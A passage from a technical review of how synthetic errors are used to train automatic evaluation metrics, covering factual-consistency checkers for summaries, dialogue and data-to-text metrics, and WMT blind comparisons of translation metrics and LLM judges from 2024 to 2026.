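One response was to make the synthetic errors more varied and realistic. In *Falsesum*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) trained a language model, T5-base, to write false summaries without any examples of them. Their program extracts phrases, such as who did something and what they did, from an article and its reference summary, and shuffles them into a list. It then blanks out some of the summary's phrases, and T5 learns to fill the gaps from the list.

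When the program generates errors, it removes the correct phrases from the list, so T5 has to choose wrong ones. This turns "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" into "Many of the children face federal fraud charges". For extrinsic errors, the correct phrases are missing during training too, which teaches T5 to invent something plausible.

Utama and colleagues added 100,000 of these examples to MNLI and trained a small checker on the result. It averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, compared with 69.0% when the added data came from FactCC and 51.4% with MNLI alone. The advantage over FactCC was largest on summaries that copy heavily from the article. The checker trained with FactCC's data had learned to accept most of these, whether or not they contained an error.

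The new data may have worked better because its errors are harder to spot without reading the article. When Utama and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise false summaries without access to the article, it was right 82% of the time on FactCC's data but only 69% on Falsesum's. A checker can therefore learn to reject many of FactCC's errors just because they read oddly, as in "Charlton coach Bordeaux had said", where a football club's name has replaced a person's.

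Realistic errors are harder to label, however. In a manual check of 200 summaries meant to be false, only 86% of those in the intrinsic-error group and 81% of those in the extrinsic-error group actually were. Sometimes T5 had filled in the original missing phrase, or another with the same meaning.

### Real summaries with labels from a language model

In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) used errors that summarisation models make on their own instead of inserting them. They had five models of different sizes summarise CNN/DailyMail articles, then used FLAN-PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, to give each summary a pseudo-label of consistent or inconsistent with its article. Small models are useful because they make many mistakes. FLAN-PaLM labelled 68% of the smallest model's summaries inconsistent, compared with 14% of the largest model's. The method produced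 1.4 million examples, and experts agreed with 89 of the 100 labels they checked.

Gekhman and colleagues mixed these examples with ANLI, a set of difficult inference examples, and trained T5-11B, which has 11 billion parameters. The model reached a ROC-AUC of 87.8 on TRUE's summaries, compared with 82.7 when trained on ANLI alone and 84.9 for its larger teacher, FLAN-PaLM. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the smaller model benefited from specialising in one task and from training on the same kind of text as the test.

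They also compared the training sets directly, using 100,000 examples from each, all based on CNN/DailyMail articles. The table shows ROC-AUC for T5-11B.

| Data added to ANLI | Tests on CNN/DailyMail | Tests on XSum | TRUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 |
| FactCC | 84.2 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Falsesum | 87.8 | 75.4 | 80.8 |
| TrueTeacher | 87.9 | 86.0 | 86.4 |

Falsesum does better than FactCC on CNN/DailyMail but worse on XSum, where its examples lowered the checker's score by almost ten points. Utama and colleagues could easily have missed this, because their benchmarks were mostly CNN/DailyMail summaries. Two other sets of inserted errors also made the checker worse on XSum, and only TrueTeacher's data improved it on both datasets.

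The XSum test is easier for TrueTeacher than it looks, though. TrueTeacher's training articles come from CNN/DailyMail, but the five models that summarised them were trained on XSum. Its training examples therefore have the style of XSum summaries, while the other methods were not trained on summaries in that style.

TrueTeacher differs from Falsesum in both its summaries and its labels, and Gekhman and colleagues tested the two effects separately. When they relabelled Falsesum's summaries with FLAN-PaLM, the TRUE average rose from 80.8 to 85.3. When they kept TrueTeacher's real summaries but flipped enough labels to make them about as unreliable as Falsesum's, the average was 85.5. With both real summaries and good labels, it was 86.4. Much of Falsesum's weakness therefore came from summaries that were meant to be false but weren't, which a stronger model could have filtered out or relabelled.

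The method also works in languages that lack the tools Falsesum relies on. Adding examples in English, French, Spanish and German to the training data of a multilingual checker improved its results in 35 of 45 languages.

### Documents with a sentence missing

The methods so far keep the document fixed and change or replace the summary. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a checker also trained on examples that keep the claim fixed and change the document. It is meant to improve on older checkers, which tend to overlook one false detail in a long sentence or fail to combine evidence from different parts of a document.

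Half of the data starts from claims written by people. GPT-3.5 splits each claim into single facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only together. If the fact is that a museum reopened in April, the sentences might be "The museum let visitors back in on the day of the lantern festival" and "The town holds its lantern festival every April". GPT-4 then writes one document that contains all of these sentences and so supports the claim, and others that each leave one sentence out. A document without the date of the festival, for example, doesn't show that the museum reopened in April. GPT-4 also checks that the remaining sentences don't support the fact.

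The other half starts with real documents, so that the checker doesn't learn only from GPT-4's writing. GPT-4 summarises a passage in one sentence. The program then deletes the passage's sentences one at a time and checks which facts in the summary the remaining sentences still support.

The two halves have only about 7,000 examples each. Together with 21,000 examples from ANLI, they were enough to train a model with 770 million parameters, which was close to GPT-4 on LLM-AggreFact at a tiny fraction of the cost:

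| Checker | Balanced accuracy, all ten sets | Average of the four summary sets | Cost of the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, the best earlier trained checker | 70.4 | 66.4 | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 74.7 | 73.8 | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1 | 73.5 | $165 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | 73.6 | $107 |

AlignScore was trained on 4.7 million examples, over a hundred times as many as MiniCheck. Additional training on 14,000 of MiniCheck's synthetic examples raised AlignScore's accuracy from 70.4% to 72.7%.

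Without the synthetic data, MiniCheck's accuracy fell by 14.8 points to 59.9%, but more than half of that drop came from a badly placed cutoff. A checker outputs a score, and these results count any score above 0.5 as "supported". With the best cutoff for each data set, the version without synthetic data reached 69.1% and the full version 75.1%. The remaining gap of six points arose because the full version separated supported from unsupported text better. A well-placed default cutoff is also useful in practice, since a developer who checks a new kind of text often has no labelled examples for setting one.

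*MiniCheck* also tests simpler ways of making training data, in which GPT-4 directly wrote a document that didn't support a claim, or inserted errors into a summary. Checkers trained on these examples did much worse, and one did worse than chance. But the test examples came from MiniCheck's own pipeline, so the results don't show how well these checkers would do on real output.

MiniCheck's labels are no more accurate than Falsesum's. Three of the researchers reviewed 80 examples and found about 79% of the labels correct. Many of the disputed cases were matters of judgement, such as whether a couple who lived in a town after their wedding had also married there.

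### A yes-or-no question for each quality

A checker has nothing to say about a summary that is accurate but dull or disjointed. Zhong and colleagues extended synthetic errors to overall quality with UniEval, which turns each quality into a question, for example "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" A T5 model with a few hundred million parameters reads the question, the summary and the document or reference. The score is

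s = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. If it assigns 0.6 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", the score is 0.75.

Reference summaries serve as good examples for every quality, and a program damages them in a different way for each:

- For coherence, it replaces one sentence with a sentence from a similar summary.
- For relevance, it replaces several sentences in the same way.
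- For consistency, it swaps names, numbers or antonyms, or cuts part of a sentence.
- For fluency, it repeats, deletes or shuffles a run of words.

UniEval first trains on about 186,000 yes-or-no questions from related tasks, including inference, grammar and general reading comprehension. It then learns the qualities one after another, using 30,000 examples for each, half of them good. A few examples of the earlier qualities are mixed in so that it doesn't forget them. UniEval uses no human ratings of summaries in training.

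The table shows Spearman's rho on SummEval. BARTScore is the strongest of the earlier metrics in the comparison that produce several scores. It measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary.

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.326 | 0.192 |
| BERTScore | 0.284 | 0.110 | 0.193 | 0.312 | 0.225 |
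| BARTScore | 0.448 | 0.382 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.385 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| UniEval without the related tasks | 0.477 | 0.403 | 0.414 | 0.395 | 0.422 |
| UniEval trained only on consistency | 0.176 | 0.472 | 0.366 | 0.176 | 0.298 |

The model in the last row, trained only on swapped names and numbers, is the best in the table at judging consistency, but on coherence it does about as well as ROUGE.

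UniEval's average tau on SummEval is 0.377, higher than MISMATCH's 0.30, even though MISMATCH trained on SummEval ratings. The comparison is rough because MISMATCH was tested on only a fifth of the summaries, but it suggests that synthetic errors designed for each quality can be more useful than a general list of error types plus about 1,300 ratings.

For dialogue, Zhong and colleagues trained another version with its own synthetic errors and tested it on Topical-Chat, a set of rated replies in conversations about given facts. Its average rho was 0.577, compared with 0.403 for USR, a metric designed for dialogue. Rho was similar across the four qualities, ranging from 0.514 for naturalness to 0.613 for coherence. The model also rated whether replies were understandable, a question it had not been trained on, with a rho of 0.468 compared with 0.327 for USR.

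It's less clear how much of this success comes from the synthetic errors. Zhong and colleagues tested UniEval without training on the related tasks on SummEval and Topical-Chat, but they tested it without the synthetic errors only on descriptions of restaurants and hotels, a task UniEval wasn't trained on. There, the average rho was 0.255 after training on the related tasks alone and 0.282 after also training on summaries with synthetic errors, a fairly small gain.

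As with SEScore, some labels penalise harmless edits. Zhong and colleagues point out that deleting a few unimportant words may leave a sentence fluent.

### Small trained metrics and LLM judges

All of these results are dated, including MiniCheck's near-tie with GPT-4, which showed that in early 2024 a small model trained on well-designed synthetic data could match the best general models at about a four-hundredth of the price. General models have improved greatly since then, so the near-tie is weak evidence of how MiniCheck would compare with a current one. Trained checkers can improve too, because better language models write and label better training data. Developers still build such checkers, including InFi-Check, the 2026 model described earlier that learns from errors written to specification.

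More recent results allow a rough comparison for overall quality. Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, prompted three open models with 27 to 72 billion parameters to list a summary's errors and then rate it. On SummEval, the models' average rho for coherence, consistency and relevance was between 0.44 and 0.48, and UniEval's was 0.48. Their average tau was slightly higher than UniEval's, at 0.39 to 0.42 against 0.38. The two papers may have grouped the summaries differently, so these small gaps don't show which approach is better. But UniEval roughly matched these prompted models from 2024, even though it dates from 2022, is far smaller and was trained without ratings.

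Unlike UniEval, the judges list the errors they find, but their scores don't always depend on the list. Terentowicz and colleagues edited the lists and had the judges produce new scores. When they added a critical error covering the whole summary, the score on SummEval stayed the same in 29% to 50% of cases. Developers should therefore be careful about treating such a list as the reason for the score.

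Even these 2025 figures are based on old summaries, because the systems in SummEval date from 2017 to 2019. Current systems write more fluently and copy less, and their mistakes are probably harder to find. A fair comparison today would need to use recent summaries with new human labels and test current LLM judges against checkers trained on data from equally recent models.

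## Agreement with human ratings of dialogue and data descriptions

A summary has to agree with its source, but its writer can choose what to include. Dialogue allows much more choice, while data-to-text, the task of describing a set of database facts in sentences, allows hardly any. The amount of choice affects which edits count as synthetic errors, because an edit is only an error if it makes the text worse.

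MISMATCH did worse on PersonaChat's dialogue than on WebNLG's data descriptions, perhaps partly because two good replies to the same message can have no content in common, though the dialogue test was too small to be sure. For example, if someone asks "What did you do at the weekend?" and the reference reply is "I went to the new museum," a system could reasonably answer "Not much, it rained the whole time." A metric based on mismatches would penalize the system's reply even though it is good.

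Suppose the data lists a museum's location and opening year. A description should give both facts and nothing else. A description that leaves out the year has an omission, one that gives the wrong year has a wrong value, and one that mentions a café has an addition.

### RUBER and randomly chosen replies

A dialogue metric can score how well a reply fits the previous message instead of how closely it matches a reference reply. *RUBER* (Tao, Mou and colleagues, 2017) does both. One part compares the word vectors of the reply and the reference, and the other is a neural network that takes only the message and the reply as input.

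They trained the network without human ratings, on about 1.4 million message–reply pairs from Douban, a Chinese forum. For each pair, the program picks a random reply from elsewhere in the training set to serve as the wrong reply. The loss is

J = max(0, Δ − s(q, r) + s(q, r⁻))

where q is the message, r is the real reply, r⁻ is the random one, s is the network's score and Δ is the margin by which the real reply should win. With a margin of 0.5 and scores of 0.7 and 0.4, the loss is 0.2. If the random reply's score falls to 0.2, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect on training.

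Nine volunteers rated replies from two systems as bad, borderline or good. One system retrieved existing replies and the other generated new ones. The table shows Spearman's rho.

| Metric | Retrieved replies | Generated replies |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, runs of up to four words | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| ROUGE | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| RUBER, comparison with the reference | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| RUBER, fit with the message | 0.43 | 0.42 |
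| RUBER, average of both parts | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Agreement between raters, on average | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The message was more informative than the reference, as one would expect if a message can have many good replies. RUBER agreed with raters almost as well as they agreed with each other, but this is a lenient standard because individual raters agreed so little. The published p-values imply about 300 replies per system, so the true correlation for generated replies, reported as 0.45, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.54.

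Random replies are easy to reject because they are usually off topic. If the reply to the question about the weekend is "Add the eggs one at a time", the network only has to detect the change of topic. A better dialogue system is more likely to write "I stayed at home, and the museum was lovely", which is on topic but contradicts itself. Some random replies are also good. "Not much, how about you?" fits many messages but would be labelled wrong in the training data.

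### DEAM and edits to a graph of meaning

Earlier metrics for judging whole conversations had the same weakness, because their developers made incoherent examples by shuffling the turns or inserting lines from other conversations. Ghazarian, Wen and colleagues (2022) argue in *DEAM* that advanced dialogue systems rarely go so completely off topic, so they made subtler errors by editing what the sentences mean.

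They used Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which turns a sentence into a graph. The nodes are concepts and the edges are relations, such as who does something and where. One language model converts a conversation into graphs, a program edits them, and a second model turns them back into sentences. There are four kinds of edit:

- **Contradiction:** The program copies part of a graph to another place and negates it or substitutes an antonym, so a speaker takes back an earlier statement.
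- **Wrong coreference:** It replaces a pronoun with another pronoun or a noun from the same conversation, so it is no longer clear who did what.
- **Irrelevance:** It replaces a concept with one from another line of the same conversation. In one example, "watch" becomes "listen", and the language model adds "to" so that the sentence stays grammatical.
- **Low engagement:** It removes a question, the most detailed line or some of the details.

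The encoder RoBERTa then learns to distinguish the damaged conversations from the originals. The metric's score is the probability that a conversation is an original. The metric uses no quality ratings. Its training conversations come from TopicalChat and PersonaChat, two collections of chats between crowd workers.

Ghazarian and colleagues tested DEAM on two other collections. FED has 125 conversations with five raters each, and DSTC9 has 2,200 conversations. The table shows rho for the same RoBERTa model trained on different data.

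| Training data | FED, coherence | FED, overall quality | DSTC9, coherence | DSTC9, overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three older methods (shuffled or replaced lines) | 0.29–0.32 | 0.20–0.25 | 0.14–0.15 | 0.14–0.15 |
| DEAM | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| DEAM without contradictions | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| DEAM without wrong coreference | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| DEAM without irrelevance | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
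| DEAM without low engagement | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| DEAM's edits on EmpatheticDialogues | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| DEAM's edits on DailyDialog | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| DEAM's edits on Ubuntu support chats | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The subtler errors clearly helped on FED, and each kind of edit contributed. DEAM also recognised conversations with shuffled or replaced lines, while models trained on such conversations did no better than chance on DEAM's examples. The choice of original conversations also mattered, since DEAM's edits applied to technical support chats worked less well on FED than the older methods applied to ordinary chats.

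The gain on DSTC9 is much smaller, and a correlation of 0.19 is too weak for judging single conversations. FED may be the easier test because 41 of its 125 conversations are between two people, so a metric can raise its correlation somewhat by telling people from chatbots. UniEval's correlation on single replies was higher than any of these.

DEAM's training data may also contain a shortcut. AMR drops some grammar, such as verb tense, so the sentences regenerated from it contain small flaws. Only the damaged conversations go through this process, so RoBERTa may partly have learned to recognise these flaws. Sending the originals through the same process without any edits would rule this out.

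Ghazarian and colleagues checked their choice of edits against 50 conversations that people had rated poorly. The four edits covered most of the common flaws. The main exception was replies that don't make sense, which are hard to produce without a source of general knowledge.

### Trained dialogue metrics and LLM judges since 2025

*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 contest, the most recent open one to compare trained dialogue metrics with LLM judges. Participants had to predict ten ratings for a whole conversation, from empathy to overall quality, using open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The organisers' baseline, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a simple prompt, came first with an average rho of 0.168.

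In *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) entered both encoders trained to predict the scores and prompted language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The contest score was the average of the absolute values of the ten correlations, so a metric got credit for ranking conversations in the wrong order. The last column below shows the average recalculated from the published correlations with their signs included.

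| Metric | Validation, signs ignored | Test, signs ignored | Test, signs counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' prompted Llama 3 | | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Elizabeth and colleagues, prompted models | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Elizabeth and colleagues, trained to predict a number | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Elizabeth and colleagues, trained to predict a class | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

When the signs of the correlations are counted, the best trained metric ties with the baseline, but all of the results are poor. The trained metrics lost most of their apparent accuracy between validation and test. For relevance, the number-predicting metric's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.79 in validation to −0.10 in test.

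Elizabeth and colleagues suspect overfitting and note that the training and test data had different rating scales. A new scale alone wouldn't lower Spearman's rho, which depends only on order. A more likely problem is a mixture of scales within the training data. Four qualities had a nominal range of 0 to 100, but most of their scores were between 6 and 10, and the trained metrics did best on these four in validation. The data combined conversations from 2023 and 2024. If the two groups were rated on different scales, a metric could have done well just by recognising which group a conversation came from.

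The test set is also very small, with 120 conversations by six students, each of whom rated their own. Random scores would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.07 with the ratings. Mendonça and colleagues also found that every metric favoured the Mistral chatbot, which people ranked much lower. With only six raters, it is hard to tell how much of this disagreement is due to flaws in the metrics and how much to the students' tastes.

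These trained metrics learned from ratings, not from synthetic errors. In *DRE*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small encoder on good replies and on deliberately misleading ones that share words with the conversation. The loss resembles RUBER's but uses distances between vectors instead of scores. They observed that LLM judges are better at recognising bad replies, while small models are better at accepting varied good ones. DRE therefore includes the small model's results in the judge's prompt and uses them again to adjust the judge's score. Zhao and colleagues report closer agreement with people than earlier methods achieved, which suggests that synthetic errors can still be useful alongside an LLM judge.

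Newer studies of LLM judges disagree about how reliable they are:

- Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025), in *MEDAL*, found that leading models often overlooked a lack of empathy, common sense or relevance. They used 600 new dialogues in six languages because most older collections contain replies from obsolete chatbots.
- *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* is less favourable to a stronger model. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.34 and 0.35 between Claude Opus 4.5 and people, for a reply's intention and style.
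- On 360 conversations with coding assistants, *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) reports a weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence.
- *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports very high correlations between LLM judges and people.

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests, and its results are among the least encouraging. Four open models rated 1,636 conversations between strangers, who had reported how well their conversation went. The best rho between a model's ratings and the strangers' reports was 0.32. When the models had to choose the better of two conversations, two of them picked the first one about 90% of the time.

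They also tested the judges on 200 phone calls about flight bookings, most of them with AI agents. People agreed with each other 84% of the time on which of two calls had handled the task better. The best judge was right 65% of the time, no better than always choosing the shorter call. The judges had at most 30 billion parameters, so the strongest current models might do better.

The size of the collection explains some of the disagreement. The table shows how large a correlation could arise by chance, using the approximate 95% limit of 1.96/√(n − 1) for n independent texts.

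| Rated collection | Texts | Ratings per text | Chance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* | 50 | | 0.28 |
| 2025 contest, test set | 120 | 1 | 0.18 |
| FED | 125 | 5 | 0.18 |
| RUBER, each system | about 300 | 9 | 0.11 |
| Conversations between strangers | 1,636 | Participants' own reports | 0.05 |
| DSTC9 | 2,200 | | 0.04 |

On the contest's test set, only four of the baseline's ten correlations exceed the limit. The correlation of 0.35 for Claude Opus 4.5 also exceeds it, but the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6.

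### XQDT and exact errors in data descriptions

Data-to-text avoids the problem of many valid replies. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, present a metric that checks a text fact by fact. Each fact is a triple of subject, predicate and object, such as (Marie Curie, birth place, Warsaw). The metric is a language model that gives each triple one of these labels:

- **Correct:** The text states the fact accurately.
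- **Incorrect:** The text states it with one wrong element or with subject and object swapped.
- **Omitted:** The text leaves it out or changes at least two of its elements.
- **Extra:** The text states a fact that isn't in the data.

A formula then turns the counts into scores:

precision = correct / (correct + extra + incorrect)

recall = correct / (correct + omitted + incorrect)

In one example, the data contains five facts about Marie Curie. The text gets three right, gives her birthplace as Krakow instead of Warsaw, leaves out the year of her death, and adds her husband and her move to Paris. Precision is 3/6, recall is 3/5, and F1, which combines the two, is 0.55. The score always follows from the listed errors. Terentowicz and colleagues note that TIGERScore, which also calculates its score from its own list of errors, has lower agreement with people as a result.

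The training data comes from WebNLG and E2E, a collection of restaurant descriptions. The program usually changes the data and leaves the text alone. The table uses an invented text, "The City Museum in York opened in 1925", and the two facts it states.

| Error | Change to the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | Add the museum's architect | The text now lacks a fact |
| Extra | Delete the opening year | The text now contains an unsupported fact |
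| Incorrect | Change 1925 to 1931 | The text now gives the wrong year |

The program can also invent a related fact, join two texts together, or swap a subject and object. Unlike editing the text, this approach keeps the text a person wrote, so the model can't learn to reject it simply because it reads oddly, as it could with FactCC's data.

The shortcut may now be in the data instead, though. One published example changes (Wildwood, price range, high) to (high, price range, Wildwood), which is obviously wrong even without the text. Another adds a fact about a restaurant called Strada to data about one called Clowns.

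Efimov-Zhang and colleagues checked 180 synthetic examples by hand, 60 for each type of error. The intended error was valid and had the right label in 169 of them (94%). However, 26 of the 180 (14%) also contained an unlabelled error, which trains the model to miss real mistakes. Unlabelled errors were most common in the examples of extra facts (11 of 60).

### Synthetic accuracy and human agreement in XQDT

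The table compares three sizes of XQDT, all based on the Qwen3 language model, with a prompted GPT-5.1 and an older entailment-based metric. The first and last columns show F1 for finding errors, in percent. The middle columns show the correlation (rho) between the metric's F1 and the F1 derived from human ratings.

| Metric | Synthetic errors, WebNLG | 4L-RP-Human (rated WebNLG texts) | WebNLG 2020, single texts | Real errors, KELM |
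|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 59.2 | 0.785 | 0.624 | 68.1 |
| Entailment metric | | 0.733 | 0.632 | |
| XQDT, 4 billion parameters | 90.4 | 0.881 | 0.645 | 57.6 |
| XQDT, 8 billion parameters | 90.9 | 0.896 | 0.632 | 68.9 |
| XQDT, 14 billion parameters | 91.7 | 0.695 | 0.637 | 47.6 |

The largest of the three models was the best at finding synthetic errors but agreed least with human ratings on two of the three tests, so synthetic accuracy would have been a poor basis for choosing a model. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model learned patterns specific to how they made the errors.

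GPT-5.1's low score on synthetic errors is partly due to strict matching. An extra fact counts as found only if all three elements match the expected triple exactly, and a prompted model has no way to determine which predicate name the data set uses. It scored 18% on extra facts. On real errors in KELM, a collection of machine-written descriptions of Wikidata facts, it scored about the same as the best XQDT model, with 95% intervals of about 59 to 77 and 59 to 78. Annotators made the KELM labels by checking and completing XQDT's own error reports, which may have favoured XQDT.

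XQDT has a large advantage on 4L-RP-Human, but on WebNLG 2020 all five metrics are within about 0.02 of each other. Its best results may therefore depend on the choice of test set as well as model size.

Even in data-to-text, people don't always agree on what counts as an error. For 2,979 rated restaurant descriptions from E2E, Krippendorff's alpha for whether a text had added information was only 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The 8-billion-parameter XQDT model also had a low F1 for that label, 23%, compared with 76% for missing information. The entailment metric did slightly better on both, at 32% and 78%, helped by handwritten templates for E2E's few kinds of fact. Because the labels are so inconsistent, the low scores for added information are weak evidence of how well either metric detects it.

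## Blind comparisons on machine translation

Most of the results so far come from developers who tested their own metrics on existing ratings, so they could try several versions and publish the best. WMT's yearly comparison of translation metrics is stronger evidence because developers have to submit their scores before the human ratings are known.

### How the blind test works

In 2026, the organisers released the translations on 23 July and closed submissions on 2 August. According to WMT26 (2026), the human ratings would not be complete until around September. Each group could enter at most two versions of a metric. The submission site immediately showed participants a correlation, but only with scores derived from simple metrics, so they could use it to find a broken file but not to tune their metric to the human ratings.

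The GEMBA V2 metric had different results on published ratings and in a blind test. *GEMBA V2* (Junczys-Dowmunt, 2025) describes an LLM judge that prompts GPT-4.1 mini ten times to list the errors in each text, discards outliers and combines the remaining scores. The metric ranked first on WMT's 2024 ratings, which were already public. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports the following year's blind results, in which GEMBA V2 had the best average of all the teams' main entries but only tied with the much older overlap metric chrF.

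The comparison can't isolate the effect of synthetic errors, because it tests finished metrics that differ in several ways. MetricX-25 trained on a small share of synthetic examples and COMET-22 on none, but MetricX-25 also has a much larger base model, more recent human ratings and a different training procedure. Any of these differences could explain a win for MetricX-25. Only ablations can isolate the synthetic examples, and in MetricX's own ablations the synthetic examples hardly changed agreement with WMT's ratings.

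### 2024, when trained metrics were on top

The 2024 comparison covered three language pairs (English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese) and used MQM ratings, mostly of single sentences. MetricX-24, which was trained partly on synthetic examples, was among the top systems. That result is now out of date because both the translations and the competing LLM judges have changed.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used three trained metrics, including MetricX-24, to score 25,824 translations from the 2025 contest without references. All three metrics are older than the ratings of these translations, so they can't have been trained on those ratings.

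| Metric | Synthetic errors in training | Tau for ranking systems | Pairs of texts in the right order | Pearson's r on the best translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | Yes, a small share | 0.29 | 58.3% | 0.495 |
| CometKiwi-XL | No | 0.17 | 56.6% | 0.071 |
| xCOMET-XL | Yes | 0.12 | 55.9% | 0.166 |

MetricX-24 was still the best of the three, but its agreement with people was low. The metrics that were best and worst at ranking systems both used synthetic errors, so using such errors doesn't predict how well a metric ranks systems. For the last column, Kanojia and colleagues took the translation that people rated highest for each of 1,409 paragraphs. MetricX-24 had a large lead here, while the other two barely separated the better of these translations from the rest.

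### 2025, when character counting beat the trained metrics

WMT made the 2025 comparison much harder. It covered 16 language pairs, 14 with ESA ratings and two with MQM. The texts were paragraphs instead of sentences, and a program chose sources likely to be difficult to translate. Each language pair had about 20 translation systems. People rated only the half of the texts on which the systems' translations differed most.

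The table shows average scores for some of the 48 entries across the 14 language pairs with reference translations. The system-level score is soft pairwise accuracy. The segment-level score is pairwise accuracy with credit for correct ties, comparing only translations of the same source.

| Metric | How it works | Synthetic errors in training | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
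| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | No metric training | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge (OpenAI o3) with a reference | No metric training | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | No metric training | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA V2 | LLM judge, ten scores per text | No metric training | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of token vectors | No metric training | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Shared character runs | No metric training | 0.789 | 0.554 |
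| BERTScore | Similarity of token vectors | No metric training | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained on ratings | Yes, a small share | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on ratings | No | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Trained on ratings, reads only the candidate | No | 0.572 | 0.494 |

LLM judges were the best at ranking systems, but three older metrics that were not trained on human ratings did better at scoring individual texts. Those three also did better than the trained metrics at both tasks. MetricX-25 and COMET-22 did about equally well, although only MetricX-25 was trained on synthetic errors.

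Lavie and colleagues call the segment-level result surprising and say it needs more analysis. The possible causes they mention are the difficult sources, the longer texts, the smaller number of texts per language pair and the wider range of languages. At the system level, they ruled out soft pairwise accuracy as a cause, because the ranking stayed almost the same when they replaced it with plain pairwise accuracy.

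The trained metrics lagged partly because developers had tuned some translation systems to score well on such metrics. When Lavie and colleagues excluded those systems, COMET-22's system-level result rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's hardly changed.

### Ties and the low segment scores of LLM judges

The way the 2025 contest treated ties probably explains some of the LLM judges' poor results on individual texts. The organisers included a control metric, Sentinel-src, that reads only the source and so gives every translation of it the same score. It is right about a pair of translations only when people also scored them equally. Its accuracy was 0.193, so people gave equal scores to about 19% of the pairs.

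LLM judges tend to choose from a few round numbers, which produces many ties. Suppose people rate two translations 82 and 74, and a judge gives both 85. The tie counts as a full error, the same as reversing their order. Tie calibration can only add ties, so it doesn't help. chrF outputs long decimals, so it almost never produces ties.

Two other results fit this explanation. GEMBA V2 combines ten scores, so its output is finer-grained, and it beat GPT-4.1 on individual texts despite using the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. On the two language pairs without references, English–Italian and English–Maasai, human ratings tied in about a third of comparisons. Claude 4's accuracy there rose from 0.352 to 0.419, but GPT-4.1's hardly changed, at 0.496.

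Overlap metrics can't run on those two pairs, but MetricX-25 can. Its segment-level accuracy was about the same as GEMBA V2's (0.514 and 0.512), but it was much worse at ranking the systems, scoring 0.583 against GEMBA V2's 0.764.

### 2026, when LLM judges led on both levels

The 2026 comparison covered 21 language pairs. WMT asked teams with limited computing power to prioritise eight of them: Czech to German and Vietnamese, Chinese to Japanese, and English to Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Indonesian and Northern Sámi. *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its translation models, reproduces part of the official results for these eight pairs and is the source for the table.

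| Metric | Synthetic errors in training | Uses a reference | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No metric training | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No metric training | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | No | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | No metric training | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU (BLEU on word pieces) | No metric training | Yes | 0.566 | 0.885 |
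| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | Yes | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | No metric training | No | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | No metric training | Yes | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | No | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The best LLM judges led by a wide margin on individual texts and by a smaller one on systems, where chrF was 0.034 behind Gemini. xCOMET-XXL, the only metric in the table known to have been trained on synthetic errors, did worse than COMET-22 on both texts and systems. xCOMET also learned to mark error spans and used different human ratings, so this result doesn't show that synthetic errors are harmful.

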